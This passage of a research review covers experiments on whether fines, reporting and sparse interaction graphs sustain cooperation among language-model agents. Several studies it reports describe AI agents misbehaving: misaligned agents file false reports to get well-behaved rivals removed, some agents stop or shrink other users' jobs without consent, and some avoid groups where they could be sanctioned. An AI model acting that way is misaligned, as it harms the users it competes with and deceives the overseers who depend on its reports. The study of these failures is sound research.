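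AI agents may not seek revenge, but an agent that reasons about its own earnings could well threaten it, because a partner that expects to lose more from a feud than it gains from a fine will let a defection pass. A platform could hide who imposed each fine, but that would protect enforcers less on a sparse graph, where an agent with two neighbours has only two suspects. One-way sanction links would protect enforcers better, because a defector couldn't fine its enforcer even though it would know which agent that was. The defector could still refuse to trade with the enforcer, unless the platform chose enforcers that weren't among the defector's trading partners.

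## Experiments with language-model and learning agents

Language models may not behave like the people in these experiments, or like the simulated agents that copy their neighbours. Researchers have placed some AI agents on fixed graphs and let others punish, but no experiment in this section does both. The evidence on graphs and the evidence on sanctions therefore come from different agents playing different games.

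### Language models on fixed graphs

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) reran the large experiment of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues on the same lattice and the same uneven network, with language models in place of people. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own earnings, and called the two moves green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise the game. They also told the agents that their neighbours were human. This changed the agents' behaviour substantially, so agents that know they are dealing with other agents may act differently.

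Nine open-weight models first played on the lattice, and their cooperation levels differed markedly. Versions of a model with altered safety training also behaved differently from the original. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it to compare fixed neighbours with the same number of new neighbours every round. The table gives average cooperation.

| | Fixed neighbours | New neighbours every round | Difference |
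|---|---|---|---|
| People, lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% | +7.6 |
| People, uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% | +8.3 |
| Llama 4, lattice | 29.1% | 23.8% | +5.3 |
| Llama 4, uneven network | 31.4% | 36.1% | −4.7 |

These averages suggest that fixed neighbours may have helped the people cooperate a little more after all, although their cooperation fell over time on both networks. But the instructions describe a game in several parts. If the same people played with changing neighbours later, experience could explain some of the gap, because cooperation tends to fall as people keep playing.

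With Llama 4, fixing the graph raised cooperation on the lattice and lowered it on the uneven network. Both differences are small and seem to come from a single run of each version. An operator could probably change cooperation more by switching models. If the difference on the uneven network is real, fixing the partners there would leave more defection to sanction.

The agents also differed less from each other than people did. On the fixed lattice, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 7 percentage points for Llama 4 and 17 for people. A uniform fine may therefore deter either nearly everyone or hardly anyone in a population built on one model. Agents often reacted more strongly than people to how many neighbours had cooperated. The low fines in the formulas depend on agents copying their best-earning neighbours, and these tests don't show whether they did.

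### Which sparse graph?

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) compared several sparse graphs with each other, all with about four neighbours per agent. The fifty agents ran on a small version of Llama 3.2. Each had a personality type written into its prompt and could treat each neighbour differently. Cooperation here means the share of pairs in which both agents cooperated.

| | Regular | Small-world, 10% rewired | Small-world, 50% rewired | Scale-free |
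|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over 20 rounds | 48% | 46% | 37% | 42% |
| Cooperation over 100 rounds | 52% | 46% | 44% | 47% |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Qiu argues that tight local clusters protected cooperators on the regular graph, while long-distance shortcuts let exploitation spread on the others. The measurements don't fit this explanation. The regular graph had the most cooperation but the least clustering, and its paths between agents were shorter than those on the small-world graph with 10% rewiring. A more obvious difference is that every agent on the regular graph had exactly four neighbours. Qiu didn't test a well-mixed population, so the results don't show whether any of these graphs raised cooperation.

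Qiu also removed parts of the prompt to see what agents were responding to. Cooperation hardly changed without the record of past moves between the two partners, but fell from about 45% to about 25% without the information on how an agent's neighbours in general had behaved. This weakens the case for refusal as a sanction, because a fixed graph makes partners meet again, but that deters nobody if agents ignore how a particular partner treated them last time. However, the model has only 3 billion parameters, and a more capable one may well make better use of its records.

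On the scale-free graph, changing the personality of the five best-connected agents raised cooperation from 28% to 67.5%. Qiu concludes that hubs determine the outcome for the whole network. But a standard approximation for this kind of graph puts the top five of fifty agents in roughly 40% of all connected pairs, so most of the increase could have come from the hubs' own interactions, without any spread to other agents.

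### Learners that are satisfied or not

A fixed graph can also help agents that neither copy others nor reason about them. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, simulated 100 agents on a ring. Each agent had a target payoff, called its aspiration level. An agent became more likely to repeat its last move if that move earned more than the target, and more likely to switch if it earned less.

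Ezaki and Masuda found that agents with two neighbours cooperated more when they kept their positions than when they were shuffled every round, if cooperating had a benefit of b = 6 and a cost of c = 1. With b = 2, keeping positions did not increase cooperation. The effect of fixed positions also shrank as the number of neighbours rose. Rand and colleagues found roughly the same pattern in people.

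Ezaki and Masuda average payoffs over neighbours and set the aspiration level at 1. With b = 6 and two neighbours, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns 6/2 − 1 = 2, enough to keep it cooperating. Two adjacent cooperators can therefore sustain each other as long as they stay in place. With six neighbours and the same b, a cooperator needs at least three cooperating neighbours to earn more than 1. With b = 2, a cooperator can never earn more than 1, so it never has a reason to become more cooperative.

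Ezaki and Masuda didn't include fines, but one can add them to the same payoffs. A defector whose neighbours all cooperate earns an average of 6 per dealing, so a fine must exceed 5 to make it dissatisfied. If only half its neighbours cooperate, the fine must exceed 2. Both thresholds are well above the fine of 1 that would deter an agent able to work out its best move, and neither depends on the number of neighbours. Smaller fines would only slow down how agents learn to defect. For these learners, a sparse graph helps cooperators survive but doesn't lower the fine needed to make a satisfied defector change its behaviour.

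### Do agents choose to be sanctioned, and to sanction?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents running the same language model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could sanction each other or a group without sanctions, then chose how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In the sanctioning group, an agent could spend 1 token to reduce another member's tokens by 3 or increase them by 1.

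Each agent would earn 40 tokens per round if no one contributed or punished, and 52 under full cooperation. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so without punishment the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. Subtracting the actual average payoff from this figure gives the approximate loss from punishment in the last column. Free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

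| Model | Chose sanctioning group | Average contribution | Free-riders | Average payoff | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
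| o3-mini, low effort | 43% | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70% | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 | 10.6 |

The last five models are trained to reason at length before answering, and several of them free-rode heavily. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing was the best strategy where nobody could enforce cooperation. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined the sanctioning group and never contributed 5 tokens or fewer. All of these runs date from early 2025, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini had only one run each, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

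Llama contributed the most, but GPT-4o earned the most because it hardly punished anyone. The agents running o3-mini at high effort earned less than a population of free-riders would have without sanctions. DeepSeek-V3, which Ng and Shen used in their market, lost about 3 tokens a round to punishment even though none of its agents free-rode. This fits the lower welfare that Ng and Shen found when they allowed sanctions. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the original experiment did the opposite.

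An agent that joins the group without sanctions removes every graph edge along which others could fine it. The o1-mini agents did this 72% of the time. An operator would probably have to make the sanction graph compulsory for agents like these. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also changed the agents' labels every round, so agents could not build up a reputation or take revenge on a particular punisher, as fixed partners could.

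### Learning to punish

In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) studied agents that learn by trial and error, using neural networks to estimate which action will bring the highest reward. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, keeping the same partner for ten rounds at a time. After each round, an agent could punish, which took 10 from its own score and 3 from the target's. An agent that punished a defector got back either part of the 10 or more than 10.

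When the refund was 7, punishing a defector left the punisher 3 worse off. The agents didn't learn to punish, and cooperation failed. When the refund was 12, the punisher gained 2, and cooperation emerged. Letting agents choose partners by reputation didn't make them willing to punish at a loss.

A fixed graph would give a punisher more than ten rounds to benefit from a reformed partner. That might not help much here, because these agents valued a reward ten rounds ahead about a third as much as an immediate one. If the operator pays the refund, each fine of 3 costs the operator 12, and Dasgupta and Musolesi's figures for the population's total reward include that money as a gain.

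They also compared rules about who may punish, which is close to varying the sanction graph. Under direct punishment, the two partners could punish each other. Under third-party punishment, two randomly chosen outsiders could punish them instead, so the number of chances to punish was the same. Cooperation was slightly higher under third-party punishment, but total reward was higher under direct punishment because agents almost entirely stopped punishing cooperators. When partners and outsiders could both punish, cooperation was highest and total reward lowest.

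This gives some support for restricting sanctions to trading partners if the aim is net welfare. However, the comparison is confounded because agents under third-party punishment could see reputations when deciding whether to cooperate, while those under direct punishment couldn't. Behaviour was broadly similar in populations of 5 to 30 agents.

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents learn to recognise harmful moves, but a built-in rule decides whether to punish and how severely. In a public goods game with five players and r = 3, a defector saves 0.4, so four punishers can make defection unprofitable with fines of just over 0.1 each. Tang and colleagues tested fines in steps of 0.1. A fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation if the sanction cost the punisher no more than 0.4. A fine of 0.3 did so at every cost they tested, up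 to 1.4.

A punisher could pay more than four times the fine without cooperation breaking down, because second-order free-riding was impossible. Tang and colleagues' rule also punishes less often if earlier fines haven't reduced defection. They compared the rule with and without this feature but left out the cost of punishing, so the comparison doesn't show how much the feature saves.

An operator can also make language models copy each other. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), eight agents shared restaurant bills, with cheap meals as cooperation and expensive ones as defection. Each agent followed an assigned strategy, such as always ordering a cheap meal and punishing those who didn't. It then compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and was more likely to copy a higher earner. Explicit punishment supported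 cooperation with different starting mixes of strategies. But this copying rule is pairwise comparison, one of the update rules under which the formulas show that a sparse regular graph doesn't lower the required fine.

### Fines that don't deter

Language models may also fail to connect a fine with the behaviour it is meant to stop. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a public goods game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Groups of four played for ten rounds, each agent had 20 tokens a round, and each token in the pot returned 0.4 to every member. In one version, agents could then pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. The last column gives the change in punishment received for each extra token contributed.

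| Parameters | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Effect of contributing on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment slightly lowered contributions at every model size. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, it raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2. Three of the models clearly punished higher contributors more than lower ones, while the largest model did the opposite. The targeting also changed a lot when Teo called the sanction a fee or a deduction instead of a punishment, so whom a model targets isn't a stable trait of any of these models.

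Fines may have failed to deter agents because the agents didn't know about them. Teo reprints the instructions that agents saw when deciding how much to contribute, and none of them mentions fines. If agents saw nothing else, the threat of a fine couldn't have influenced them, and at most they would have noticed that they had earned less. The result is therefore weak evidence that language models ignore sanctions, though it is better evidence that some of them choose targets for sanctions badly.

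Unlike the people in Leibbrandt and colleagues' experiment, these agents showed almost no sign of revenge. The correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next ranged from −0.13 to +0.12. But according to the punishment prompt, targets wouldn't know who had punished them, so agents had nobody in particular to retaliate against.

### False reports

In most of these experiments, punishers could see who had defected. On a real platform, an enforcer often depends on reports, and agents can lie in them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this problem in three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds.

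- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents write social media posts for products and compete for votes from simulated users.
- In the chatbot environment, the same number of agents answer user requests in pairs, and the simulated users vote for the better answer.
- In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents take fish from a shared lake, where the stock can collapse if they take too many.

Each environment has rules adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Agents can report each other for breaking the rules, and if the platform removes an agent, it earns nothing from then on.

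Half the agents in each population were misaligned. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt made these agents by fine-tuning Qwen3-Next on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. In other runs, they prompted the misaligned agents to win at all costs, and the most explicit prompts included instructions to use reports as a weapon.

Under the simplest system, a single report removed an agent. The misaligned agents, which had been trained on bad data, broke the rules more often than the well-behaved agents. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the misaligned agents also filed a much larger share of false reports, without being told to. The system removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as misaligned ones, so it was almost useless.

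In the fishing environment, the same misaligned agents reported mostly accurately. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the reporting agent's incentives. Removing any marketing rival frees up votes, whether or not the rival has broken a rule, while in fishing the agents worth removing are those that take too much, because they threaten everyone's catch. Agents prompted to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

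### Two features that made reporting more robust

Ye and Steinhardt then compared ways to filter reports. Having a small language model check each report before removing anyone helped in almost every case, but the platform pays for every check, and a liar can file another report in the next round. Removing any agent whose report failed the check deterred liars, but it punished honest mistakes as harshly as systematic lying.

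The best results came from tracking how reliable each agent's reports had been, and from making the penalty grow with each false report. In the simpler version, an agent with v confirmed reports and f false ones has a reliability of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts with a reliability of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score, and checks the target only when the score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a record of lying needs other agents to report the same target.

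An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. Ye and Steinhardt's final version counts each false report more heavily than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as 3 false reports, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The table shows the reliability of an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports.

| True and false reports filed | All count equally | False ones count triple | Penalty also grows each time |
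|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 of each | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 10 of each | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The agent can keep lying at the same rate under fixed penalties because its reliability settles at a constant level, whereas growing penalties keep lowering its reliability.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each system by comparing how fast it removed rule-breakers with how fast it removed agents that had broken no rule. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The first three columns cover agents trained on bad data. The last column gives the lowest score across all twelve combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent.

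| System | Marketing | Chatbot | Fishing | Lowest of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every report removes its target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Track reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Track reliability, with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The last system ranked first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations. Removing false reporters worked better against agents explicitly ordered to abuse the system, because those agents lied so often that they were easy to catch. Compared with checking every report, growing penalties also reduced the computing used for checks in eight combinations, by up to 37%, but increased it by 71% in the worst case.

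These savings came from better filtering rather than a sparser graph, since Ye and Steinhardt never restricted who could report whom. They varied the number of agents and how many of the top posts marketing agents could see, but neither meaningfully changed the rate of false reports. This suggests that giving agents fewer rivals to report wouldn't make them more honest.

Restricting reports could also leave some agents without an honest witness. If half the agents are misaligned and only three randomly chosen neighbours may report an agent, the chance that all three are misaligned is about one in eight. With eight neighbours, the chance is one in 256.

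Which agents are connected may matter more than how few connections there are. An operator could let an agent's customers and suppliers report it, but not its direct rivals. In the marketing and chatbot environments, this would remove most of the motive for false reports, but it would also exclude rivals, which probably watch each other most closely.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

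To find out whether a sparse graph makes sanctions cheaper for AI agents, an experiment has to vary the graph and the sanctions together. The simplest design has four treatments:

| | No sanctions | Partners may fine each other |
|---|---|---|
| Same four partners throughout | A | B |
| Four new partners every round | C | D |

Each population could contain 100 agents playing the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Every agent would make four deals a round in all four treatments. Agents should be able to treat each partner separately, and to fine a named partner after seeing what it did. This avoids the problem in Li and colleagues' experiment, where punishing was an alternative to cooperating or defecting. The prompt should also mention possible fines before agents decide whether to cooperate.

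Comparing A with C gives the effect of fixed partners on their own. The effect of sanctions is the change from A to B with fixed partners and from C to D with changing ones. The difference between those two changes is what matters for the cost of sanctions.

Comparing only total spending on sanctions could be misleading. Suppose sanctions raise cooperation from 20% to 60% at a cost of 80 credits when partners change, and from 50% to 70% at a cost of 50 credits when partners are fixed. The total cost is lower on the fixed graph, but each percentage point of cooperation gained costs 2.5 credits instead of 2. It would be fairer to compare the cost of reaching the same level of cooperation in both settings, which requires testing several sizes of fine.

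Testing a fine of 0.5 for every defection would be especially informative, because under death-birth updating that fine is enough when agents have four fixed partners but not when their partners change. If fixed partners also helped agents that work out their own best move, it would probably be because those agents expected to meet again.

The five meanings of "cheaper" each need their own measurement:

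| Meaning | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Smaller fine | The lowest fine that keeps defection below 10% of moves in the last 20 rounds |
| Smaller outlay per enforcer | The average amount agents spend on fines per round, and the most that any one agent spends |
| Smaller total outlay | All spending on fines until defection stays below 10% |
| Higher net welfare | All payoffs after fines and their costs, compared with the same graph without sanctions |
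| Less monitoring and lost trade | How much text agents read to check on partners, and how many worthwhile deals they refuse |

Some populations will never get defection below 10%. Leaving them out would make sanctions look cheaper than they are, so the results should include their spending over the whole run. Every agent also makes four equally valuable deals a round, so the design can't show how much trade is lost because the graph forbids certain deals. Measuring that would require deals of different value, so that an agent is sometimes forbidden to deal with its best partner.

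As with Li and colleagues' ring, another treatment would be needed to separate the effect of the graph from the effect of repeated dealings. Here, that treatment could divide the population into twenty closed groups of five, so that everyone still keeps the same four partners.

Each population counts as one observation. If cooperation in repeated runs of the same treatment has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about eight populations per treatment would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects of sanctions. The four main treatments would therefore need 32 populations. Running each for 50 rounds would take about 240,000 language-model calls, if one call covers all of an agent's moves in a round and another covers its fines. That would test one size of fine and one model, and the spread between models in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' results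 is a strong reason to test several models.

The experiment should also record how many fines hit cooperators. If a platform relies on reports, some populations should include misaligned agents like Ye and Steinhardt's, because sanctioning that is cheap among honest agents might not be cheap once the platform has to check for lies. Finally, the experiment should run once with agents that decide for themselves and once with an operator that regularly replaces low earners with copies of their successful trading partners. The lower cost that the formulas predict for a sparse graph could appear only in the second case.

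## What deployed multi-agent systems add to the account

Most of the theory assumes that the graph stays fixed, that agents copy their neighbours and that enforcers notice a defection at once. Operators of real systems restrict which agents may deal with each other, so the graph is sometimes nearly fixed. Agents in these systems rarely copy their neighbours, though, and how soon enforcers notice a defection depends on how quickly agents read their messages. Operators seem to publish almost nothing about what sanctions cost them, so most of the evidence here comes from test systems that resemble products.

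### How operators restrict interaction

The simplest restriction is an allowlist of the agents that each agent may contact. Srinivasan and colleagues ran their software teams on a program called magelab, in which a single configuration file sets every agent's role, tools and permitted contacts. With a program like this, an operator can impose a sparse graph by editing a few lines.

Operators can also route all work through a coordinator, as in that software team, where the coders had no links to each other. Or they can build a fixed pipeline. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a step starts only when the steps it depends on have finished, and messages travel along set routes. A pipeline is very sparse, but most of its edges run one way. If a research agent passes sloppy notes to a writing agent, the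 writing agent can't sanction it by withholding help, because it wasn't giving any, so somebody else has to impose a fine.

Many newer systems change their interaction graphs while they run. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes one that prunes redundant links to save tokens and another that changes which agents take part in each query. The system in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) picks links during a task, partly by how reliable each agent has been. These graphs are sparse but not fixed, so agents may not stay connected to the same partners long enough for clusters or reciprocity to develop.

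An allowlist for messages also doesn't limit access to shared resources. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of 4 to 16 agents a common budget of computing tokens, with each agent working for a different user. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. A sparse message graph wouldn't have prevented this interference, because the shared budget connected every agent to every other. The operator would have had to divide the budget as well to make the dealing graph sparse.

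### Who changes an agent's strategy

A language model can change its behaviour from one deal to the next. *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2024) tested how Llama 3 70B responds to the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. In 100 trials of each case, the model always cooperated if both sides had just cooperated, never if only one had, and 49% of the time if neither had. When the prompt also described how often the model and its neighbours had cooperated in the past, the rate after neither side had cooperated ranged from 0% to 100%. The model was responding to conduct and couldn't have been copying the top earner, because the prompts didn't include any neighbour's earnings.

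Developers and owners change strategies too. A developer's new release may change thousands of agents on the same day. Owners can switch to whatever strategy works best for others, and Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, expects that people may copy, select or use high-earning agents more often. The table matches these cases to the update rules in the formulas.

| Who changes the strategy, and how | Nearest update rule | Does the b/k discount apply? |
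|---|---|---|
| The agent reasons about its next deal or answers its partner's last move | Best response or reciprocity | No |
| The developer replaces the model everywhere at once | None | No |
| The owner switches to the top setup on the whole market | Imitation on a complete graph | Hardly at all |
| The owner compares its setup with one trading partner's | Pairwise comparison | No |
| The owner compares its setup with all its partners' and may keep its own | Imitation | Yes, but it is smaller |
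| The operator clones a high earner, and the clone displaces a neighbour | Birth-death | No |
| The operator fills a vacancy with a copy of a neighbour | Death-birth | Yes |

The last case needs agents that do the same job as their trading partners. A fleet of regional delivery agents that lend each other vans would qualify, if the operator replaced a retired agent with a copy of one from a bordering region and slightly favoured those with better results. A pipeline would not qualify, because a copy of the writing agent can't do the research agent's work. Even in the fleet, the operator would probably select too strongly for the formulas to apply, so I expect the full b/k discount to be rare in practice.

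### How long a slow alarm lets defection pay

*Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) models what happens when news of a defection takes time to spread. Two companies each station an agent at each of n sites. The sites become active one per round, in random order, and the two agents at the active site play a prisoner's dilemma. If one defects, the other sends an alarm through the network. Agents that receive the alarm pass it on and defect from then on.

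Let τ be the number of rounds an alarm needs to travel between the two sites that are furthest apart. A company that starts defecting can then cheat at up to τ + 1 sites before the alarm catches up with it. If T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection, cooperation can last when

T ≤ R + (R − P) × (n − τ)(n − τ − 1) / ((2n − τ)(τ + 1)).

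The condition averages over all the rounds in which a company could start to defect. The fraction shrinks as τ grows, and reaches zero when τ is n − 1.

In an example with twenty sites and a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, alarms cross one link per round. The defecting company gains 1 at each site it cheats and loses 2 at each site the alarm has reached.

| Network of twenty sites | Links | Slowest alarm (τ) | Sites cheated before the alarm | Defecting pays from | Deterred on average? |
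|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connected | 190 | 1 | 2 | Round 19 | Yes |
| Star | 19 | 2 | 3 | Round 17 | Yes |
| Four-by-five grid with wrapped edges | 40 | 4 | 5 | Round 14 | Yes |
| Ring | 20 | 10 | 11 | Round 5 | No |

A company that starts defecting in round 5 on the ring gains 1 at each of eleven sites and then loses 2 at each of the last five, so it finishes 1 ahead. If all the sites were connected, it would gain 2 and then lose 28. These figures assume the slowest possible alarm, but the average site on the ring is only about five links away, so defecting there is less profitable than the table suggests.

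The star has one link fewer than the ring and its alarms arrive five times as fast, but none get through if the hub fails. *Dynamic Generation of Multi-LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes this trade-off. An operator can keep the dealing graph sparse and still avoid most of the delay by broadcasting alarms to everyone.

A message between software agents crosses a link almost instantly, so the longer delay is probably the wait in the recipient's inbox. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' environments, personal assistants put together a shared food order or booking, and one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but had it in context when placing the order in only 47% to 67%. The order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when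 the agent had it in context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it didn't.

Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check. The messages were requests rather than alarms, but an unread alarm would similarly give a defector extra time.

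### What the missing links cost

*Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* cites an earlier comparison in which sparse communication graphs preserved or improved agents' reasoning while using less computing.

The results depend heavily on the task, though. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), agents solved a colouring problem on every kind of graph tested, because each agent needed to know only about its neighbours. When all the agents had to agree on something, only the complete graph succeeded consistently. It took three rounds however many agents there were, while the sparser graphs failed despite using far more time and tokens. Trading in pairs resembles the colouring problem, but a joint decision to expel a defector requires agreement. Agents on a sparse graph may therefore be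 able to fine their neighbours but not to agree on whom to ban.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, weigh accuracy against the spread of errors. In their benchmark, each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' independent answers. If each answer is right 65% of the time, an agent with four neighbours is right 76% of the time, and it needs sixteen neighbours to reach 90%. But an agent with more neighbours also passes its mistakes to more agents.

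They tested the second effect by planting a false claim among six agents running Grok 4.3:

| | Two neighbours | Four neighbours | Five neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours that adopted the claim at once | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Share of the other agents that ever adopted it | 20% | 33% | 33% |

On each graph, one third of the neighbours that heard the claim adopted it, because the prompts stated how reliable the claim and the agent's own source were, and the model always chose the more reliable one. The experiment therefore shows how exposure grows with the number of neighbours, but not how easily agents believe errors. Niu and colleagues also calculate that extra links don't help an error spread widely if each sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours.

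An agent that repeats a false claim in good faith gains nothing by it, so there is no temptation for a fine to offset, and reducing such errors does not in itself make sanctions cheaper. Errors do raise the cost of sanctions when partners mistake them for defection. Suppose two agents follow the rates that Chen and Ilami's team measured for Llama 3 70B, and one of them defects by accident. Both defect in the next round, and on average they need about six more rounds to return to mutual cooperation. An agent with fewer partners has a larger share of its trade at stake during that time.

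### When checking is nobody's job

The difficulties described so far arise because agents lack information. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' software teams had access to the information they needed but often didn't check it. In one task, a manager and eight coders built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. In a second task, they built a news recommender that had to attract views and avoid misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most versions of the tasks about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

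The table shows how teams compared with a single agent, in percentage points.

| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases caught | −59 | −36 | −35 | −1 | −5 |
| Share of recommendations free of misinformation | −3 | −17 | −12 | −14 | −15 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so an operator can't predict a team's behavior from its model's capability.

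To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm, or tried to fix it. Averaged across models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 points lower for teams than for single agents. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. In the recommender task, the same behaviours explained 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. Because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, the analysis supports but does not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap in the sepsis task.

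Compared with the ordinary team, naming one coder as safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points, and adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32. In the recommender task, the lead alone added only 1.5 points, but the lead and the specification together added 8.5. Peer review among agents didn't reliably help in either task. If an operator lets every agent fine defectors but requires none to, the same lapse could occur even if no agent is selfish. Assigning a particular enforcer to each agent would be an easy precaution.

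The sparse graph may have caused part of the problem. When Srinivasan and colleagues added a group chat for all nine agents, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by 54 percentage points with Mythos Preview and 16 with Opus 4.7, but fell by 3 with Opus 4.6. Most of the loss with Mythos Preview disappeared once the coders could talk to each other.

### One agent for each user, or one for all

Agents on a commercial platform usually work for different people, as they do in *Worse Together*. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams with one agent per user against a single coordinator that served everyone. They tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four environments, usually with 20 runs per scenario.

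| | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared token budget: value of finished jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of changes merged in time | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patients booked and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The first two rows are percentages of the best possible result. In the fourth environment (personal assistants), the coordinator honoured the user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did.

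Agents in these teams could message each other freely. When Paliskara and colleagues removed the message channel, Opus 5 teams fell from 30% to 7% of the best result with the token budget. In the clinic, the same change raised their success rate from 69.5% to 81.0%, probably because agents could still share information through patient notes. The study compares full communication with none, so it doesn't show how teams would do with a sparse graph.

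Larger teams sharing the token budget also had more agents that did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, so size may not be the only reason.

Instructions closed much of the gap without any sanctions. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then succeeded 95.3% of the time, more often than the coordinator. In the software release, Opus 5 agents did about as well with only a list of priorities as with a team lead. An operator should probably try clearer instructions before it introduces fines.

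The takeovers in the token-budget environment also show that it can be hard to decide what to sanction. Runs in which agents interfered with other users' jobs usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without interference. Fining every takeover would protect individual users but could lower the group's total value.

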